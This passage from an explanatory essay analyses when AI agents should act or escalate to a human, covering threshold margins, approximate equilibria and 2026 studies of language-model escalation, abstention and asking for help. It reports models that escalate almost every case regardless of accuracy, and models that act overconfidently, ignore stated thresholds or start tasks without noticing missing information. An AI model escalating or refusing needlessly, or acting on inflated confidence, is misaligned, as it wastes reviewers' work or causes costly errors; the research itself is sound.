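With a margin of 0.05, the agent escalates whenever its estimate of *p* is below 0.80 instead of 0.75. If *p* is really 0.79, acting would cost 0.84 and escalating costs 1, so the margin wastes 0.16. The waste approaches 0.2 as *p* approaches 0.80. In general, a margin of *m* wastes at most *mw* per decision, and only when *p* falls between the two thresholds. If 10% of decisions fall there, spread evenly, the average waste over all decisions is 0.01.

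In return, the margin protects against overconfidence. An agent that overestimates *p* by 0.05 and has no margin acts even when *p* is only 0.70, at a cost of 1.2 instead of 1. With the margin, it acts only when *p* is at least 0.75, as it should. But if it overestimates *p* by 0.20, it still acts whenever *p* is at least 0.60. If it underestimates *p*, it already escalates too often, and the margin makes this worse.

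A margin that suits one pair of costs may not suit another. If an error costs 50 instead of 4, the threshold is 0.98, and adding 0.05 would make the agent escalate everything. The designer could instead limit the waste to 0.2 per decision, which gives a margin of 0.004. But that margin gives little protection against overconfidence. An agent that overestimates *p* by 0.05 would still act at probabilities as low as 0.934, where acting costs 3.3 and escalating costs 1. When errors are very costly, the designer needs accurate probabilities more than a margin.

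### Approximate equilibria

An agent that escalates at a near-tie gives up a small gain, so the resulting profile may not be an SPE. It can still be an *ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium* (ε-SPE), which Brice defines as a profile where no player can gain more than ε in any subgame by changing only their own strategy. An ordinary SPE is the case where ε is 0.

If the agent's payoff from acting in G2 were 2.001, (Escalate, Approve) would no longer be an SPE, but it would be a 0.001-SPE. A margin also makes the default less sensitive to human error. In the original G2, if the human mistakenly blocks with probability *e*, acting is better than escalating by 2*e*, so an agent with a margin of 0.02 keeps escalating as long as *e* is below 1%.

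However, tolerating small losses can bring back equilibria that a strict preference had removed. Suppose approving in G1 gives the human 2.001 and blocking gives 2. Then the only SPE is (Escalate, Approve). But (Act, Block) is a 0.001-SPE, because the human could gain only 0.001 by switching to Approve after an escalation. Both players get about 1 less in this 0.001-SPE than in the SPE. A small ε limits what a player can gain by switching alone, but doesn't guarantee payoffs close to those of an exact equilibrium.

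Small losses also add up over a long game. Suppose every planned action is within δ of the mover's best, given the planned later play, and no player moves more than *n* times. Then no player can gain more than *n*δ by changing her whole strategy. She can gain at most δ at her last decision, at most δ from the decision before it plus another δ later, and so on back to her first decision. The profile is therefore an *n*δ-SPE.

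In the example with costs of 1 and 4, an agent that makes 20 decisions with a margin of 0.05 wastes 20 × 0.2 = 4 in the worst case, the cost of one error. Limiting the worst-case total to 1 would require a margin of 0.0125, which would cancel very little overconfidence. With the 0.05 margin, if only 10% of the decisions fall within it, spread evenly, the expected waste is 0.2.

### Randomising at near-ties

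Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, treat near-ties differently. They simulate AI agents and humans playing repeated games in which each player has two actions. The simulated humans weigh losses more heavily than gains. When a player's two best actions differ in value by less than 0.1, the player chooses at random, taking action *a* with a probability proportional to

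exp(*V*(*a*)/1.3),

where *V*(*a*) is the value of the action. This formula is called *softmax*. According to the text, all agents follow this rule, but the paper's pseudocode includes it only for simulated humans who learn as they play.

Softmax chooses almost at random here. The player takes the better action about 52% of the time if the values differ by 0.099, but always takes it if they differ by 0.101. In G2, if acting gives the agent 2.05, it would escalate about 49% of the time, giving the human about 1.5 on average. The escalation default with a margin of 0.1 would give the human 3.

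Randomising makes more sense in games such as matching pennies, one of Waldner and colleagues' games, than in G2, where nobody gains from being unpredictable. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players are indifferent and choose each option with equal probability, and a player with a fixed rule for ties would become predictable.

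With three or more actions, softmax can also select one that is much worse than the best. If the values are 2, 1.95 and 0, the rule applies because the best two are close, but the formula gives the worst action a probability of about 10%. The average loss is then about 0.22, more than twice the margin. Even when the average loss is small, the action chosen can be a bad one. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2020) points out that an approximate equilibrium allows a player to take an action with a low payoff with a small probability. Designers who want to randomise should therefore do so only among the actions within the margin.

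### Escalating partway through a task

The threshold rule assumes a single decision, but an agent working through a long task can escalate at any step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) simulates a junior model that takes 40 steps to produce an answer. After each step, the model updates the probability that its answer will be right, then either continues or hands the task to a senior model that is right 90% of the time. The penalty is 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for handing over and 1 for a wrong answer.

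At the last step, the junior should hand over if its probability of being right is at most 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. At earlier steps, the best threshold is only between 0.02 and 0.08. Another step is cheap and may show whether the answer is going well, so it usually pays to wait. A simpler rule, which compares handing over now with finishing the task and ignores what the junior might learn, hands over 68% of tasks and gets 93.4% right. The best rule hands over 40% and gets 96.0% right. (Both beat the senior's 90%, but only because the simulation makes the senior no worse at hard tasks than at easy ones.)

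The early thresholds are low only because each step adds little to the total loss and does no damage. If the loss from a step exceeded the combined loss from handing over and from the senior's expected errors, the junior should hand over immediately. In the model, nothing can go wrong before the final answer, but a coding agent can delete a file halfway through a task.

Shaikh then made some failing tasks look like successful ones to the junior. When this affected 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the junior handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%. The junior's estimate for these disguised tasks is far above the threshold, so a small margin wouldn't help. Shaikh's first test with real models, two coding models of different sizes, used a constant threshold and so didn't test the advice about timing.

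### How eight language models escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where language models set their thresholds. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, served as a check.

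Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It usually also saw a statement of how accurate a simple rule was for such cases, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loan. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

All eight models escalated less often as accuracy rose, but they started from very different rates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates. They call the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the model's *implicit threshold*.

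| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | About 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. The models had no information about costs in these tests, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. By the threshold rule, a threshold of 53% would be right if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and 92% would be right if it cost 12.5 times as much. A company that replaced one model with another could unintentionally change how often its system escalates. Size doesn't predict the direction of the change, since the larger Qwen model escalates more than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini escalates less than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

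In the crash dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of the time, and for most of them the accuracy information made little difference.

To estimate the models' implicit confidence in their own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy statement and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). The measure is indirect because it assumes that implicit confidence affects escalation in the same way as a stated accuracy.

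A single margin wouldn't correct these errors because they go in both directions. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. These errors nearly cancelled out, so its average estimate was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%. A margin large enough for the comments would make it escalate even more of the loans it could have handled.

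The researchers next told two models that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for acting. They also tested the models with more room to reason before answering. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
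| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen improved substantially only with both changes, while GPT-5-mini benefited from each one separately. These percentages give every mistake equal weight. If escalating costs 1 and a wrong action costs 4, acting at 74% accuracy adds only 0.04 to the expected cost compared with escalating, while acting at 40% adds 1.4. A model that errs mainly near the 75% threshold therefore does less harm than its score suggests.

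Finally, the researchers trained the smaller Qwen model on written examples of the calculation. If the stated accuracy is 70% and an error costs four times as much as a review, the expected cost of acting is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 times the cost of a review, so the model should escalate. The trained model was almost perfect, even on the film dataset, which it hadn't seen in training. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report a single error, in a case where acting and escalating had the same expected cost. It counts as an error only because their convention is to act when there is a tie.

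The training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. Without the accuracy statement, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it made the correct choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

These experiments also leave out most of what makes a sequential game difficult. The human who receives an escalation has no choice to make, and her review has a fixed cost and is always correct. No earlier move depends on what she would do later, and no escalation affects the next one. In G1, the agent needs to know the probability that the human will approve, which it can't get from a good estimate of its own accuracy.

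### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Other experiments let a model abstain. Abstaining differs from escalating because nobody else takes over, but the decision has the same form. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, this threshold is about 99%.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models hardly changed how often they abstained. Telling the models to base the decision on their confidence made little difference. The researchers then applied the threshold rule outside the model, using its reported confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten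 models improved but still scored below 0, the score for never answering, because even an exact rule gives poor results when the reported confidence is too high.

Confidence affects whether models abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they strengthened a pattern associated with high confidence, and more when they weakened it. They also found that models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but the models did not follow the threshold closely. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when the stated threshold was only 10%.

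Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. An evaluation that counted only abstentions would have made these models look cautious, although they were responding to the wording, not the threshold.

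DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did get gains from stating the costs, possibly because their models were also given an accuracy figure, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to judge their own accuracy. Another of Moon's tests suggests that this difference matters. When the prompt stated the probability that an answer was right, a larger model, Qwen3-14B, responded clearly to the threshold. When it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. The small models barely responded even when the prompt stated the probability.

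A designer can avoid this problem by having an ordinary program compare the model's estimated probability with the threshold and add any margin. Moon tried this after correcting the small models' estimates using questions with known answers. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction didn't always work on other questions. When Moon fitted it to one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models did worse at the 75% threshold than if they had never answered. The designer therefore needs test cases that resemble the agent's work.

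### Gaps that agents don't notice

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for help during longer tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, agents were asked to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database but weren't told how short a quick stop was. The agents could ask a simulated human, another language model that answered only questions about the missing information.

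The table shows the results for the database tasks. Agents had three attempts at each task and passed if one succeeded.

| Model | Tasks passed with full information | Tasks passed when the agent had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
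| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 10% when it had to ask, compared with 67% to 85% with full information. The pass rates were low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. These were leading models in early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The skill also seems trainable. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it passed more tasks, including kinds it hadn't trained on.

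Many of the gaps became visible only after the agent started work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. An agent that decides only at the start whether to escalate would therefore miss most of them.

A margin for near-ties wouldn't have prevented these failures. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by searching or guessing, so its chance of succeeding without asking was close to zero, well below any sensible threshold. They found that the GPT models in particular tended to start work without identifying the gaps. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap has no reason to compare acting with asking, so a tie-breaking rule never applies.
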